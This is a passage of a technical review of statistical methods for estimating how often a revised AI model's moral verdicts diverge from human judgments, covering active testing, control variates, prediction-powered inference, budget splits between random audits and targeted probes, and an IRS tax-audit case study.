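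Methods for choosing training examples do not necessarily work for choosing test examples. Training methods often avoid cases whose right answer is inherently noisy, because a model can learn little from them, but in testing that noise is part of the loss. Kossen and colleagues found that a popular training rule, based only on uncertainty that more data could reduce, gave less precise estimates than selecting by total uncertainty. An evaluator who used such a rule on moral cases would tend to neglect the contested ones.

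### How many labels active testing saves

In their largest experiments, Kossen and colleagues trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures and estimated each one's loss on random test sets of 1,000, using ensembles of similar networks as surrogates. To match the precision of random sampling, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels on the two easier image collections and about half as many on the hardest, which had 100 categories. The savings were similar when they estimated the accuracy of one of the classifiers. Accuracy is closer to a drift rate than loss is because it counts each error equally.

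Those savings are larger than we would expect from the example pool, and two features of the experiments may help explain why. The researchers gave every case a minimum probability, which prevents the largest weights. They also reported the median squared error over 1,000 random test sets, and a few very bad estimates barely affect a median. The mean squared error, which determines the standard error, can be large even when the median is small.

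The original method retrains the surrogate on new labels during testing, which takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a language model. Instead of retraining, Berrada and colleagues put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt, then kept the surrogate fixed while it made predictions for the whole pool. They evaluated Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of financial news, whether a sentence is subjective, and whether a forum post contains hate speech. They used up to 400 labels from pools of 2,200 to 10,000 texts.

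The squared estimation error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, which corresponds to a standard error about 18% smaller, or roughly the benefit of 50% more labels. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for the model ten times its size. Gemma-3 4B, which is smaller still and from a different family, also worked well as a surrogate for Llama models. On a harder test of general knowledge, active testing usually kept its advantage but lost it in the most difficult setting.

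These results favour small, fixed surrogates, but they probably overstate how many labels active testing would save when estimating a drift rate. The experiments measured logarithmic loss, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. A few confident mistakes can make up much of the total loss, so finding them improves the estimate considerably. A drift rate counts every divergence once, so a good selection rule improves the estimate less.

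Purificato and colleagues provide a broader but less reliable comparison of eight selection strategies on 18 datasets, covering text classification, summarization, part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition. They report needing up to 95% fewer labels while staying within 1% of the result on the full test set. But the strategies differed little from each other or from random sampling, and none was best in every case. The more elaborate strategies also depended more on the choice of language model and on how the texts were converted into numbers.

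The study's selection procedure is a problem in addition to its simple weights. It adds the highest-scoring cases at each step, so a case's normalized score is not its probability of being labeled, and weighting by the inverse of that score does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. The small differences between strategies are therefore weak evidence about how properly randomized active testing with LURE would perform.

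### Judging the error from a single run

An evaluator with human raters runs an evaluation once, so they can't measure its error by repeating it thousands of times, as researchers can on data with known labels. Berrada and colleagues propose estimating the error with a *bootstrap*, which resamples the results already collected. The evaluator multiplies each observed loss by its LURE weight, then draws a new set of the same size from these products with replacement and averages it. The spread of the averages from 1,000 such draws estimates the standard error.

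The method has no theoretical guarantee, because an ordinary bootstrap assumes independent observations and each draw in active testing depends on the earlier ones. In the experiments, approximate 95% intervals for the size of the estimation error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most settings once there were at least 100 labels. These figures do not give the coverage of an interval for the drift rate itself.

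A bootstrap also can't account for divergences that the sample missed. In the four-case pool, 30% of samples contain no divergence. Every weighted loss in them is zero, so the estimate would be 0% and the bootstrap would put its error at zero. In a larger pool, the risk comes from divergences to which the surrogate assigned a very low probability, since a single one can have a large weight. The evaluator should inspect the weights as well as the bootstrap result.

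Purificato and colleagues instead stop labelling when the weighted and unweighted averages of the collected labels differ by less than 0.01. With their own selection strategy, this happened after 50 of a possible 1,000 labels on a collection of film reviews. But the two averages can agree while both are far from the true value, and the "estimation error" in these stopping experiments was only the gap between them. The model's accuracy on the full collection was 96%, so even a random sample of 50 would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. If an evaluator applied this rule directly to losses, both averages would be zero until the first divergence appeared, so she would usually stop after one label.

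### What could change with moral labels

No published experiment appears to have applied active testing to moral verdicts. The nearest task in these studies is hate speech classification, where 11% of the sentences were labeled "hate". The proof that LURE is unbiased also applies to moral labels, but the savings in labels may not carry over.

Disagreement between raters is the most obvious difference. Berrada and colleagues had one clear failure, when they used the 70-billion-parameter model as its own surrogate on film reviews. They traced it to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 reviews on which the model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabeled, and removing the 136 worst cases solved the problem. The surrogate had been confident about these reviews, so they had a low chance of selection and a large weight when selected. The smaller surrogate had worked well on the same data.

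Minority views act like wrong labels when the reference is the majority verdict. Suppose the surrogate accurately predicts majority verdicts for the three groups in the example pool, but each case is labeled by one rater, who departs from the majority 10% of the time. With 400 labels, the standard error rises from 1.05 to 1.93 points for active testing and from 1.34 to 1.84 for a random audit. Active testing becomes slightly worse than the random audit because the surrogate assigned low scores to 8,000 cases on which 11.6% of the labels will show a disagreement. If the surrogate instead predicts a single rater's answer, active testing's standard error is 1.77 points. Rater error still biases the estimate in each of these designs.

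The random-person rate leaves even less room for improvement. If between 10% and 50% of people disagree with the model on every case, the most contested cases should ideally be only 2.2 times as likely to be selected as the least contested, so uniform sampling is already close to optimal.

It may also be harder to find a surrogate that makes different mistakes. A random forest and a neural network learn to recognize clothes in different ways, but language models from different companies may depart from people's moral judgments in the same direction, as Kirgis found for breaches of loyalty and authority. Several such models could agree on the cases where all of them differ from people. It might help to give the surrogate some human answers from an earlier measurement, particularly if they include cases where people and models disagree.

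Updating the surrogate during labelling can change how raters judge cases. As the surrogate learns which cases are suspicious, the queue may contain more clear wrongdoing, and Levari and colleagues found that people's standards can shift when the mix changes. A case's label would then depend on when the evaluator selected it, which LURE can't correct. Keeping the surrogate fixed avoids this but makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

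A first test could use existing data, such as Russo and colleagues' collection of Reddit verdicts, instead of new raters. A researcher could treat the majority verdict on each case as the reference and reveal it only for the cases each method selects. Repeating this thousands of times would show whether LURE has a smaller standard error than a random audit or a stratified sample of the same size. Drawing one verdict per case instead of using the majority would show how much of any advantage remains when raters disagree.

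## Using AI predictions to reduce error without adding bias

Active testing uses a surrogate's predictions to choose which cases people judge, but not to compute the rate. In the example pool, this leaves the predictions for 9,600 unlabelled cases unused. An evaluator can use them to make the estimate more precise, and the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are wrong.

### Correcting a predicted rate

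Suppose a cheap model predicts the human verdict on every case in the pool. Comparing its predictions with the revised model's verdicts gives a predicted loss $\tilde\ell_i$ for each case. The average of these losses is a predicted drift rate, $\tilde R$. On the $n$ randomly drawn cases that people have labelled, the evaluator also knows the real loss, so she can add the average gap between the two:

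$$\hat R = \tilde R + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\ell_j - \tilde\ell_j\right).$$

Over repeated samples, the average gap has expected value $R - \tilde R$, so adding $\tilde R$ gives an estimate with expected value $R$, however bad the predictor is. If the labelled cases had unequal selection probabilities, she weights each gap as she would weight a loss.

The old model is the easiest predictor to obtain, because the evaluator has already stored its verdicts. Its predicted loss is 1 on the 800 changed cases and 0 elsewhere, so $\tilde R$ is the verdict change rate, 8%. Suppose a random audit of 400 cases includes 40 changed cases instead of the expected 32, and finds 34 divergences. The plain average is 8.5%. The predicted losses in the sample average 10%, so the average gap is −1.5 points and the corrected estimate is 6.5%.

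In this sample, the correction made the estimate worse. Changed cases were overrepresented, so the estimate was too high, but the correction treated every changed case as a divergence when only 40% are.

Filling in the predicted labels without a correction would give 8.0%, which is close to the true 7.8% only by coincidence. The second revision considered earlier, which changes 400 verdicts, also has a drift rate of 7.8%. Filling in the old model's verdicts for that revision would give 4%, and replacing 400 of them with real labels would raise the estimate only to about 4.2%.

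### Choosing the strength of the correction

The evaluator can apply part of the correction. If $\bar\ell$ and $\bar{\tilde\ell}$ are the average real and predicted losses in the random sample, the estimate becomes

$$\hat R_\lambda = \bar\ell - \lambda\left(\bar{\tilde\ell} - \tilde R\right).$$

The strength $\lambda$ is 0 for a plain average and 1 for the full correction. The term in brackets is a *control variate*. It measures how far the sample's predicted losses differ from the pool's. It averages to zero over repeated samples, so subtracting any fixed multiple of it adds no bias.

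The variance is lowest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,\tilde\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\ell)} ,$$

which is 0.0258 / 0.0736 = 0.35 in the example. With 400 random labels, the standard error is 1.34 points without the correction, 1.25 at the best strength and 1.53 at full strength. In the sample with 40 changed cases, a strength of 0.35 subtracts 0.7 points from 8.5% and gives 7.8%.

The standard error of 1.25 points matches that of proportional stratification because both methods remove the error from sampling too many or too few changed cases, leaving only the variation within the changed and unchanged groups. Changed cases diverge 40% of the time and unchanged cases 5%, so each surplus changed case raises the expected number of divergences in the sample by 0.35. The correction, at its best strength of 0.35, subtracts that amount. Stratification prevents the surplus by fixing the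 number of changed cases in advance. An evaluator who has already stratified gains nothing from using the old model's verdicts again, since the control variate is zero in every sample.

Applying the correction at full strength helps only if the predictor is very accurate. With two possible verdicts, the gap $\ell_j - \tilde\ell_j$ is nonzero exactly when the predictor mispredicts the human verdict. The variance at full strength therefore depends mainly on the predictor's error rate, while the variance of a plain average depends on the revised model's. The old model disagrees with people on 9.4% of cases and the revised model on 7.8%, so the full correction increases the standard error. A predictor that was wrong on 4% of cases would reduce the standard error to about 1.0 point, but a developer who had such a predictor might choose to use it instead of the model under test.

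Probabilities are more useful than yes-or-no predictions. If the predictor gives a 40% chance of divergence for changed cases and 5% for unchanged ones, it is best to use the predictions at full strength, and the standard error is again 1.25 points. If the probabilities are overconfident, a smaller $\lambda$ is better.

The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the evaluator sets $\lambda$ before seeing the labels, for instance from an earlier revision. If she estimates $\lambda$ from the same sample, its errors can be correlated with the control variate, and the product of the two may not average to zero. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* proves that the bias from its method of estimating $\lambda$ disappears as the number of labels grows.

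### Active statistical inference

The same predictions can also guide which cases people label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, make a separate random decision on each case and label it with probability $\pi_i$. If $s_i$ is the predicted chance of divergence, their estimator for a drift rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i + (\ell_i - s_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right),$$

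where $\xi_i$ is 1 if the case gets a label and 0 otherwise. Since $\xi_i/\pi_i$ averages to 1, the predictions cancel and the estimate is unbiased. For a fixed pool, its variance is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\ell_i-s_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right).$$

Zrnic and Candès have a further term, because they estimate the average for the wider population from which the pool came.

The best selection probability is proportional to the root-mean-square prediction error, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\ell_i-s_i)^2]}$. If the predicted probabilities $s_i$ are well calibrated, this equals $\sqrt{s_i(1-s_i)}$. A case with a 95% chance of divergence is then as likely to be selected as one with a 5% chance, whereas the active testing rule $\sqrt{s_i}$ would select it more than four times as often. Here the predictions already account for most of the likely divergences, so labels are most useful where the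 outcome is uncertain.

The table assumes accurate predictions for the three groups used earlier, with divergence rates of 40%, 25% and 2%, and ignores the finite-pool correction.

| Method with 400 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random audit, no predictions | 1.34 points |
| Random labels with predictions | 1.20 |
| Active testing with selection by $\sqrt{s_i}$ | 1.05 |
| Predictions used for both selection and correction | 1.02 |
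| Three strata with Neyman allocation | 1.02 |

As with active testing, using the predictions twice gives no advantage over good stratification when they only sort cases into three groups.

For binary outcomes, Zrnic and Candès use a simpler score, $2\min(s_i, 1-s_i)$. When every predicted chance is below one half, this score is proportional to $s_i$. In the example, using it gives a standard error of 1.34 points, no better than a random audit. They recommend mixing such a rule with uniform selection, and an equal mix reduces the standard error to 1.02 points.

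One test of active inference used a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election to estimate approval of the candidates' political messaging. The predictor was trained on half of the respondents, using background information such as age and party affiliation. Active inference needed over 85% fewer labels for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump than random sampling without predictions. It needed about 25% fewer for each than random sampling with the same predictions. Most of the reduction in this survey therefore came from good predictions, and less came from active selection.

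With a predictor trained on only ten responses and never updated, active selection did worse than uniform sampling with the same predictions. When the predictor was updated after every 100 answers, active selection needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

### Prediction-powered active testing

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* adds a control variate to LURE, the weighted estimator used in active testing. With the LURE weights $v_m$, the estimate is

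$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\left(\ell_{i_m} - \lambda(\tilde\ell_{i_m}-\tilde R)\right).$$

The adjusted losses in brackets have the same pool average as the real ones, so LURE's proof of unbiasedness still applies for any fixed $\lambda$. The method uses one model to predict the losses and can use another as the surrogate. It selects cases in proportion to the square root of the expected squared adjusted loss, with a small uniform component that keeps every probability above zero.

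The best $\lambda$ depends on the selection rule, which depends on $\lambda$, so the researchers suggest fixing $\lambda$ at 1 or 0.5. When the real and predicted losses vary by similar amounts, $\lambda = 1$ reduces the variance if the correlation between the estimate and the control variate is above 0.5, and $\lambda = 0.5$ does so if it is above 0.25. The correlation in the example is 0.35. With random labels, the standard error is 1.27 points at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.53 at $\lambda = 1$, which is consistent with these thresholds.

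The researchers compared the method with random sampling, LURE and active surrogate estimators on four regression datasets and two image collections, using up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. The method usually had the lowest median squared error, though on one image collection the method at full strength did about as well as random sampling. LURE did worse than random sampling on both image collections, which the researchers attribute to the surrogate's poor predictions of the losses. The control variate made the estimate less sensitive to the surrogate's mistakes because it removed some of the variation before weighting.

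They also tested the selection rule and the estimator separately. Changing only one did not explain the gains, which came from using both. The experiments measured squared error and logarithmic loss, so the results may not carry over to a count of divergent verdicts.

### Pro-active inference

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, choose the next case from everything still unlabelled and can update the predictor after each answer. At step $t$, let $O$ be the set of cases already labelled, $s_i^{(t)}$ the current prediction for case $i$, and $q_t$ the probability of drawing the chosen case $i_t$. The method computes

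$$\phi_t = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i\in O}\ell_i + \sum_{i\notin O}s_i^{(t)}\right) + \frac{\ell_{i_t}-s_{i_t}^{(t)}}{N q_t}$$

and averages these values over all the draws. The first part combines known losses with current predictions, and the second corrects the predictions. As with PURE, each $\phi_t$ averages to the true rate whatever came before, so the final estimate is unbiased for any number of labels fixed in advance, provided that the predictor and the selection probabilities at each step use only earlier answers.

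Fixing the number of labels has an advantage over deciding separately at random whether to label each item, as Zrnic and Candès do. If a predictor misses many divergences and predicts few false ones, most of the corrections are positive, so a sample that happens to be larger than planned overestimates the rate. Wu and colleagues prove that, under ideal selection and a small labelling fraction, separate decisions have about $1/(1-\bar b^2)$ times the variance of their method. Here $\bar b^2$ measures how consistently the prediction errors share a sign, from 0 when they cancel to 1 when all have the same sign. The difference in variance could matter for moral verdicts, since a predictor that resembles the revised model will tend to underestimate that model's divergences.

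The experiments covered eight datasets with binary outcomes, including income, malware and the accuracy of language models on exam questions. The researchers set aside the dataset on credit card fraud because its intervals were unreliable. On the remaining seven, pro-active inference usually beat the sequential version of Zrnic and Candès' method. It also beat uniform sampling without predictions on five, but did worse at every budget on the other two. Those two were a dataset of chemical compounds tested against HIV and a Pew survey that asked whether people had lost money to an online scam.

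The uniform baseline was weaker than an ordinary random audit because it divided by the planned number of labels instead of the actual number. For an outcome with frequency $\theta$, this makes the variance proportional to $\theta$ instead of $\theta(1-\theta)$. The variance doubles when the outcome occurs half the time, so some of the reported gains may be too large. The two losses to this baseline are also stronger evidence against the method than losses to an ordinary audit would be.

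Pro-active inference did worse than random sampling with predictions on the HIV compounds, the scam survey and the malware files. On all three, the first update tended to make the predictor less accurate. When Wu and colleagues froze the initial predictor, the method did better than that baseline on all three. On the income data and the two language model collections, where updating helped, freezing removed the method's advantage. The researchers used the full set of labels, which an evaluator would not have, to measure the effect of updating. With 400 moral labels, a fixed predictor is the safer default unless an earlier measurement shows that updates improve it.

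They also found that their first formula for the variance sometimes made intervals too narrow. It subtracts the squared difference between the true rate and the rate that the current predictions imply, but has to use a running estimate in place of the true rate. Random error in that estimate makes the squared difference too large on average, so the formula subtracts too much. Their correction adds back

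$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\left(\frac{\ell_{i_s}-s_{i_s}^{(s)}}{N q_s}\right)^2\sum_{k=s}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k^2} .$$

If the weighted gaps are all similar in size, this adds about 9% of their average squared value to the variance with 50 labels and 1.6% with 400. The researchers recommend using it by default.

### Filling in the losses without a correction

Unlike the other methods, *Active Surrogate Estimators* uses a surrogate model to predict the loss on every case in the pool and takes the average of these predictions as the estimate. Human labels affect the result only by improving the surrogate. The method needs no selection probabilities, so the evaluator can always choose the case that would most improve the surrogate's predictions of the losses that matter. An unusual label also cannot distort the result through a large weight.

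However, the estimate is only as accurate as the surrogate. If the surrogate predicts divergence on 40% of changed cases and 0.5% of unchanged ones, the estimated drift rate is 3.7% instead of 7.8%. More labels help only if they lead the surrogate to raise its prediction for unchanged cases.

When the surrogate is good, the reduction in random error can be worth the bias. In experiments with image classifiers, the method had much lower error than LURE with up to 50 labels. The researchers kept the surrogate fixed, so the estimate used none of those labels and depended entirely on the surrogate's training data. In another experiment, they removed all the sevens from the training data of a digit classifier and its surrogate, then tested the classifier on all ten digits. The method beat random sampling when they retrained the surrogate on the new labels, but performed poorly when they didn't.

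A revision can create the same problem for moral verdicts, because a surrogate trained on human answers to one set of cases may be wrong about another. An evaluator with only 20 labels might still prefer the surrogate's prediction to a random audit with a standard error of 6 points. But she should report it as a prediction, since a bootstrap of the labels would not measure the surrogate's bias.

### Predictors that share the model's errors

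Critics can object that using one AI model to measure another's distance from people is circular. The predictor may have learned from the same human moral data as the revised model, or may even share its weights. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a moral prediction system whose 1.75 million training judgments came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. It also reports that language models tend to express exaggerated, almost deterministic preferences where people's are more graded. A predictor with these faults may share the revised model's errors.

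The objection is decisive against filling in predictions, but much weaker against a corrected estimate. In the most circular case, the evaluator uses the revised model's own verdict as the predicted human verdict, so every predicted loss is zero. The filled-in drift rate is then also zero, but the corrected estimate becomes the plain average of the real losses, as in a random audit.

The table shows what happens with other predictors when the evaluator applies the full correction to 400 random labels. Every corrected estimate averages 7.8%.

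| Predictor | Filled-in rate | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Revised model's own verdict | 0% | 1.34 points |
| Old model's verdict | 8.0% | 1.53 |
| Coin flip on every case | 50% | 2.84 |
| 40% chance of divergence if changed, 5% if unchanged | 7.8% | 1.25 |
| 40% if changed, 0.5% if unchanged | 3.7% | 1.26 |

The predictor in the last row misses 90% of the divergences on unchanged cases, but the estimate is almost as precise as with the accurate predictor above it. This is because an error shared by every case in a large group shifts the predicted rate, and the real labels correct that shift. Shared errors reduce precision more if the same predictor also chooses the cases, as in active testing. Selecting cases by this predictor's expected error, with no uniform component, raises the standard error to about 1.3 points, compared with 1.20 for the accurate predictor.

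The loss of precision can also be hard to detect. The credit card dataset that Wu and colleagues set aside had 223 frauds among 142,404 transactions, and the initial predictor gave 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraud. When they labelled 2.5% of the transactions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 64.6% of the time for pro-active inference and 63.4% for prediction-powered active testing, compared with 92.1% for random sampling, with or without predictions. The researchers suspect that samples with none of the confidently missed frauds gave a low estimate and a small standard error. They had already applied their variance correction, but it can't account for cases missing from the sample. Moral divergences in the example pool are about 50 times as common as these frauds, but a rare kind of serious divergence could cause the same failure.

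Avoiding circularity also requires a predictor that has not trained on the labels used to correct it. If the predictor had memorized all 400 answers, its predictions would match the labels on those cases, and the correction would not remove its errors on other cases. The evaluator can train the predictor on an earlier measurement, or update it during labelling, as pro-active inference does, using for each correction a prediction made before the new answer arrived.

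The labels must also come from people who have not seen the revised model's answers. Neither a better predictor nor a different $\lambda$ can correct an error in the labels.

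## Dividing a fixed budget between random audits and targeted probes

An evaluator usually wants to use her 400 labels both to estimate the drift rate and to find divergent cases that the developer can study and correct. Changed cases are better for finding divergences because they diverge more often, but a precise estimate requires many labels on unchanged cases, which contain most of the divergences.

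### What each extra find costs

The table shows the trade for a stratified sample. As before, the standard errors ignore the finite-pool correction.

| Labels on changed / unchanged cases | Standard error | Expected divergences found |
|---|---|---|
| 65 / 335 | 1.20 points | 43 |
| 150 / 250 | 1.31 | 73 |
| 200 / 200 | 1.44 | 90 |
| 300 / 100 | 2.02 | 125 |
| 400 / 0 | no unbiased estimate | 160 |

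The first row is Neyman allocation, the most precise split. Each label she moves from an unchanged case to a changed one finds 0.35 more divergences on average, but the standard error rises faster as she moves more labels. Labeling 200 changed cases instead of 65 finds 47 more divergences and adds 0.24 points to the standard error. Going from 200 to 300 finds 35 more and adds 0.58 points. Moving the last 100 labels would also find 35 more, but it would leave her with no information about unchanged cases.

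A purely random audit finds about 31 divergences, with a standard error of 1.34 points. The split of 150 and 250 finds more divergences and has a smaller standard error.

The number of divergences found is only a rough measure of discovery, because a developer may learn less from twenty examples of a known fault than from one example of a new fault. Labels on changed cases can't reveal a fault that both versions of the model share. If 50 of the unchanged cases have one such fault, a sample of 335 unchanged cases has an 84% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 100 has a 42% chance. An evaluator who spends nearly the whole budget on probes will find more divergences but is less likely to find a kind she did not suspect.

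### A decision rule

A simple way to divide the budget is to set the largest acceptable standard error, buy the smallest audit of unchanged cases that meets it, and spend the rest on changed cases.

For a limit of 1.5 points, she needs to label 185 unchanged cases, which leaves 215 labels for changed ones. She can expect to find about 95 divergences, more than twice as many as under Neyman allocation. The 215 labels also give an estimate of net drift with a standard error of 0.53 points. She would expect to find 71 divergences with a stricter limit of 1.3 points and 124 with a looser one of 2 points. A limit of 1 point would require about 575 labels, so no split of her 400 can meet it.

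The limit on the standard error should depend on the decision that the drift rate will inform. If the developer would respond in the same way to a rate of 6% or 10%, labels used to distinguish the two are wasted. US government agencies have worked to an explicit limit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study of tax audits, cites 2018 guidance that asked agencies to estimate the share of their payments that were improper to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.53 points. Later guidance gave agencies more discretion.

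The rule requires a guess at the divergence rate among unchanged cases, and guessing too low is the more dangerous error. If the true rate were 8% instead of 5%, the split of 185 and 215 would have a standard error of 1.85 points. Planning for 8% would take 297 unchanged cases. If the rate then turned out to be 5%, she would find about 56 divergences instead of 95, which is a large loss in exchange for protection against a low guess.

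### A uniform share in every draw

The rule above assumes two groups. When a suspicion score ranks cases individually, the evaluator can mix random and targeted selection within each draw. With probability $a$, she picks a case uniformly from the whole pool, and otherwise she picks one according to the score. If the score alone would select case $i$ with probability $t_i$, its total chance is

$$q_i = \frac{a}{N} + (1-a)\,t_i .$$

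The probability $q_i$ of drawing item $i$ is never less than $a/N$, where $a$ is the uniform share, so the simple weight $1/(Nq_i)$ is never more than $1/a$. With a uniform share of one half, no label has a weight above 2. LURE, the weighted estimator for draws without replacement, has the same cap if the uniform share stays the same at every step.

The next table applies this to the example pool. She draws the targeted cases at random, with replacement, from the 800 changed cases.

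| Uniform share $a$ | Largest weight | Standard error, 400 draws | Divergences drawn, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.22 points | 48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.51 | 96 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.13 | 128 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.38 | 147 |

A share of 0.87 gives the lowest standard error for this kind of mixture. An even mixture sends about 216 draws to changed cases and 184 to unchanged ones, which is close to the decision rule's split and gives nearly the same standard error. At a share of 0.1, each divergence on an unchanged case adds 2.5 points to the estimate, and the sample contains fewer than two such divergences on average, so the estimate is still unbiased but of little use to a reviewer.

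The cap also limits the damage from a bad score. For a true rate $R$ and $M$ draws, the standard error can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{R/a - R^2}{M}} ,$$

whatever the score. With an even mixture and 400 draws, this is 1.94 points, so the worst case is about 1.4 times the standard error of a random audit. With a share of 0.1, the limit is 4.4 points.

The evaluator must weight every case according to its total chance of selection, $q_i$, even if the case came from a uniform pick. The evaluator could instead average only the uniform picks, which is also unbiased but leaves out the targeted data.

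### Keeping the audit separate

Some evaluators will accept that loss because it makes everything else simpler. They estimate the rate from a random audit alone and choose probes in any way they like, so they don't have to calculate selection probabilities. A colleague with a hunch can add a case to the probes, and an early discovery can lead to a search for similar cases.

In the example, a random audit of 200 cases has a standard error of 1.90 points. If the evaluator spends the other 200 labels on randomly chosen changed cases, she finds about 96 divergences across the two samples. The even mixture finds the same number with a standard error of 1.51 points. To reach a standard error of 1.5 points with a separate audit, she would need 320 audit labels. That would leave only 80 for probes, and she would find about 57 divergences in all, compared with 95 under the decision rule.

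The audit must still draw from the whole pool, including cases already on the list of probes. If a case is in both, one label can serve both purposes. Removing probed cases from the audit to avoid labeling them twice would leave out the most suspicious cases, and the audit would then understate the rate.

### Counting chosen probes exactly

She can remove the probed cases safely if she adds them back in the calculation. Let $C$ be the set of $n_C$ cases she chose, $D_C$ the number of divergences among them, and $\hat r$ the share of divergences in a random audit of the other cases. The estimate is

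$$\hat R = \frac{D_C + (N-n_C)\,\hat r}{N} .$$

The chosen cases add no sampling error, since all of them are labeled. The audit gives an unbiased estimate of the rate in the remaining cases, so the sum is also unbiased.

Suppose an auditor picks 200 suspicious cases by hand from a set of 10,000 and finds 110 divergences. The other 9,800 cases contain 670 divergences, a rate of 6.8%, so a random audit of 200 of them will find about 14. If it finds exactly 14, or 7%, the projected total for those 9,800 cases is 686, and the estimated rate for the whole set is (110 + 686) / 10,000, or 8.0%. Over repeated audits, the estimate averages the true rate of 7.8%, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The plain average of all 400 labels would be about 31%.

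This calculation lets the evaluator choose probes however she likes. She can look at each answer before picking the next case, and she can stop probing when discoveries become rare and move the remaining labels to the audit. The estimate stays unbiased because the audit is a random sample of the remaining cases. But the list of probed cases must be final before the audit's answers come in. If the audit reveals a worrying case and she then probes similar ones, those later probes are useful to the developer but are not included in the formula.

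Hand-picking is worthwhile only if it beats random selection among the changed cases. Suppose all 200 of her picks were changed cases. She can then stratify the audit of the remaining cases, using 25 labels on the other 600 changed cases and 175 on the unchanged ones. The standard error falls to 1.62 points, and she finds about 127 divergences. To find as many by drawing randomly within each group, she would need roughly 300 labels on changed cases and 100 on unchanged ones, and the standard error would be about 2 points.

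If her picks had been no better than chance, with 80 divergences instead of 110, she would find about 99 divergences with this design, with a standard error of 1.63 points. She would find just as many by drawing the same 225 changed and 175 unchanged cases at random, but the standard error would be 1.54 because each randomly drawn case, unlike a hand-picked one, also provides information about the others in its group.

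### A test on tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also has to divide its audits between random and targeted ones every year. It examines about 15,000 tax returns, chosen by stratified random sampling, nearly line by line to estimate how much tax people fail to report. A recent estimate of this shortfall, the "tax gap", was 441 billion dollars. To recover money, the IRS also audits returns that a risk model flags as suspicious. Only the random audits count towards the estimate of misreporting on individual returns, so this is the arrangement with a separate audit. Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid correctly, but the IRS also uses them to discover new kinds of misreporting, which a risk model trained on known kinds could miss.

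Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether a single selection could serve both purposes. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the correct answer was known, as the whole population. Each year a simulated agency could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. A random forest used 500 pieces of information about each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would reveal. Audit results arrived a year late, so the first two years' selections were random. The researchers ran every method on the same 20 random subsets of the data.

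Their own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, has four steps.

1. It takes a fixed number of returns with the highest predicted adjustments.
2. It transforms the other predictions with an adjustable curve. A steep curve favours high-risk returns, and a flat one brings selection closer to uniform.
3. It groups returns with similar transformed scores into bins and gives each bin a selection probability $\pi_h$ that is proportional to its average score, with an optional minimum.
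4. For each of the remaining $m$ audits, it draws a bin with these probabilities and then a return at random from that bin.

A return in a bin of $N_h$ returns is therefore selected with probability $m\pi_h/N_h$. Each bin must hold at least $m$ returns so that it can't run out. The estimate counts the top-scored returns exactly and weights the others by the inverse of their selection probability. In the two best settings, the top-scored returns took 80% of the budget, or 480 of the 600 audits.

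The table gives the total tax recovered over the nine years. The bias and the standard deviation are percentages of the true average adjustment, and the last column is the share of audits that changed the tax by less than $200.

| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Standard deviation | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only, model estimate | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
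| 10% random, model estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random share only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, favouring revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, favouring precision | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the tax returns with the highest predictions recovered the most money but gave the most biased estimate. The estimate used a random forest's predicted adjustments for every return in the population, not a plain average of the selected returns, but it was still biased because the forest was trained mostly on selected cases. Choosing one audit in ten at random reduced the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%.

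Estimating from only that random tenth removes the bias in theory, but it leaves about 60 audits a year, and the standard deviation rose to 37.4%. The 4.3% bias in the table is probably chance, since averaging 20 such noisy estimates still leaves some error. Increasing the random share to 40% cut the standard deviation to 20.6%, but recovered only $33.1 million.

Adaptive bins had a lower standard deviation at similar revenue. The adaptive-bin setting that favoured precision recovered $0.8 million less than the design with a 10% random share, but its standard deviation was about a third lower. Part of that reduction comes from making 120 of the 600 audits random instead of 60. A design with a 20% random share is a fairer comparison because it also has about 120 random audits. It recovered $38.7 million with a standard deviation of 29.9%, and adaptive bins did better on both measures. The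 paper reports that the two adaptive-bin settings had 16% and 35% lower variance than the 10% design, but these figures match the reductions in standard deviation. The variances fell by about 31% and 57%.

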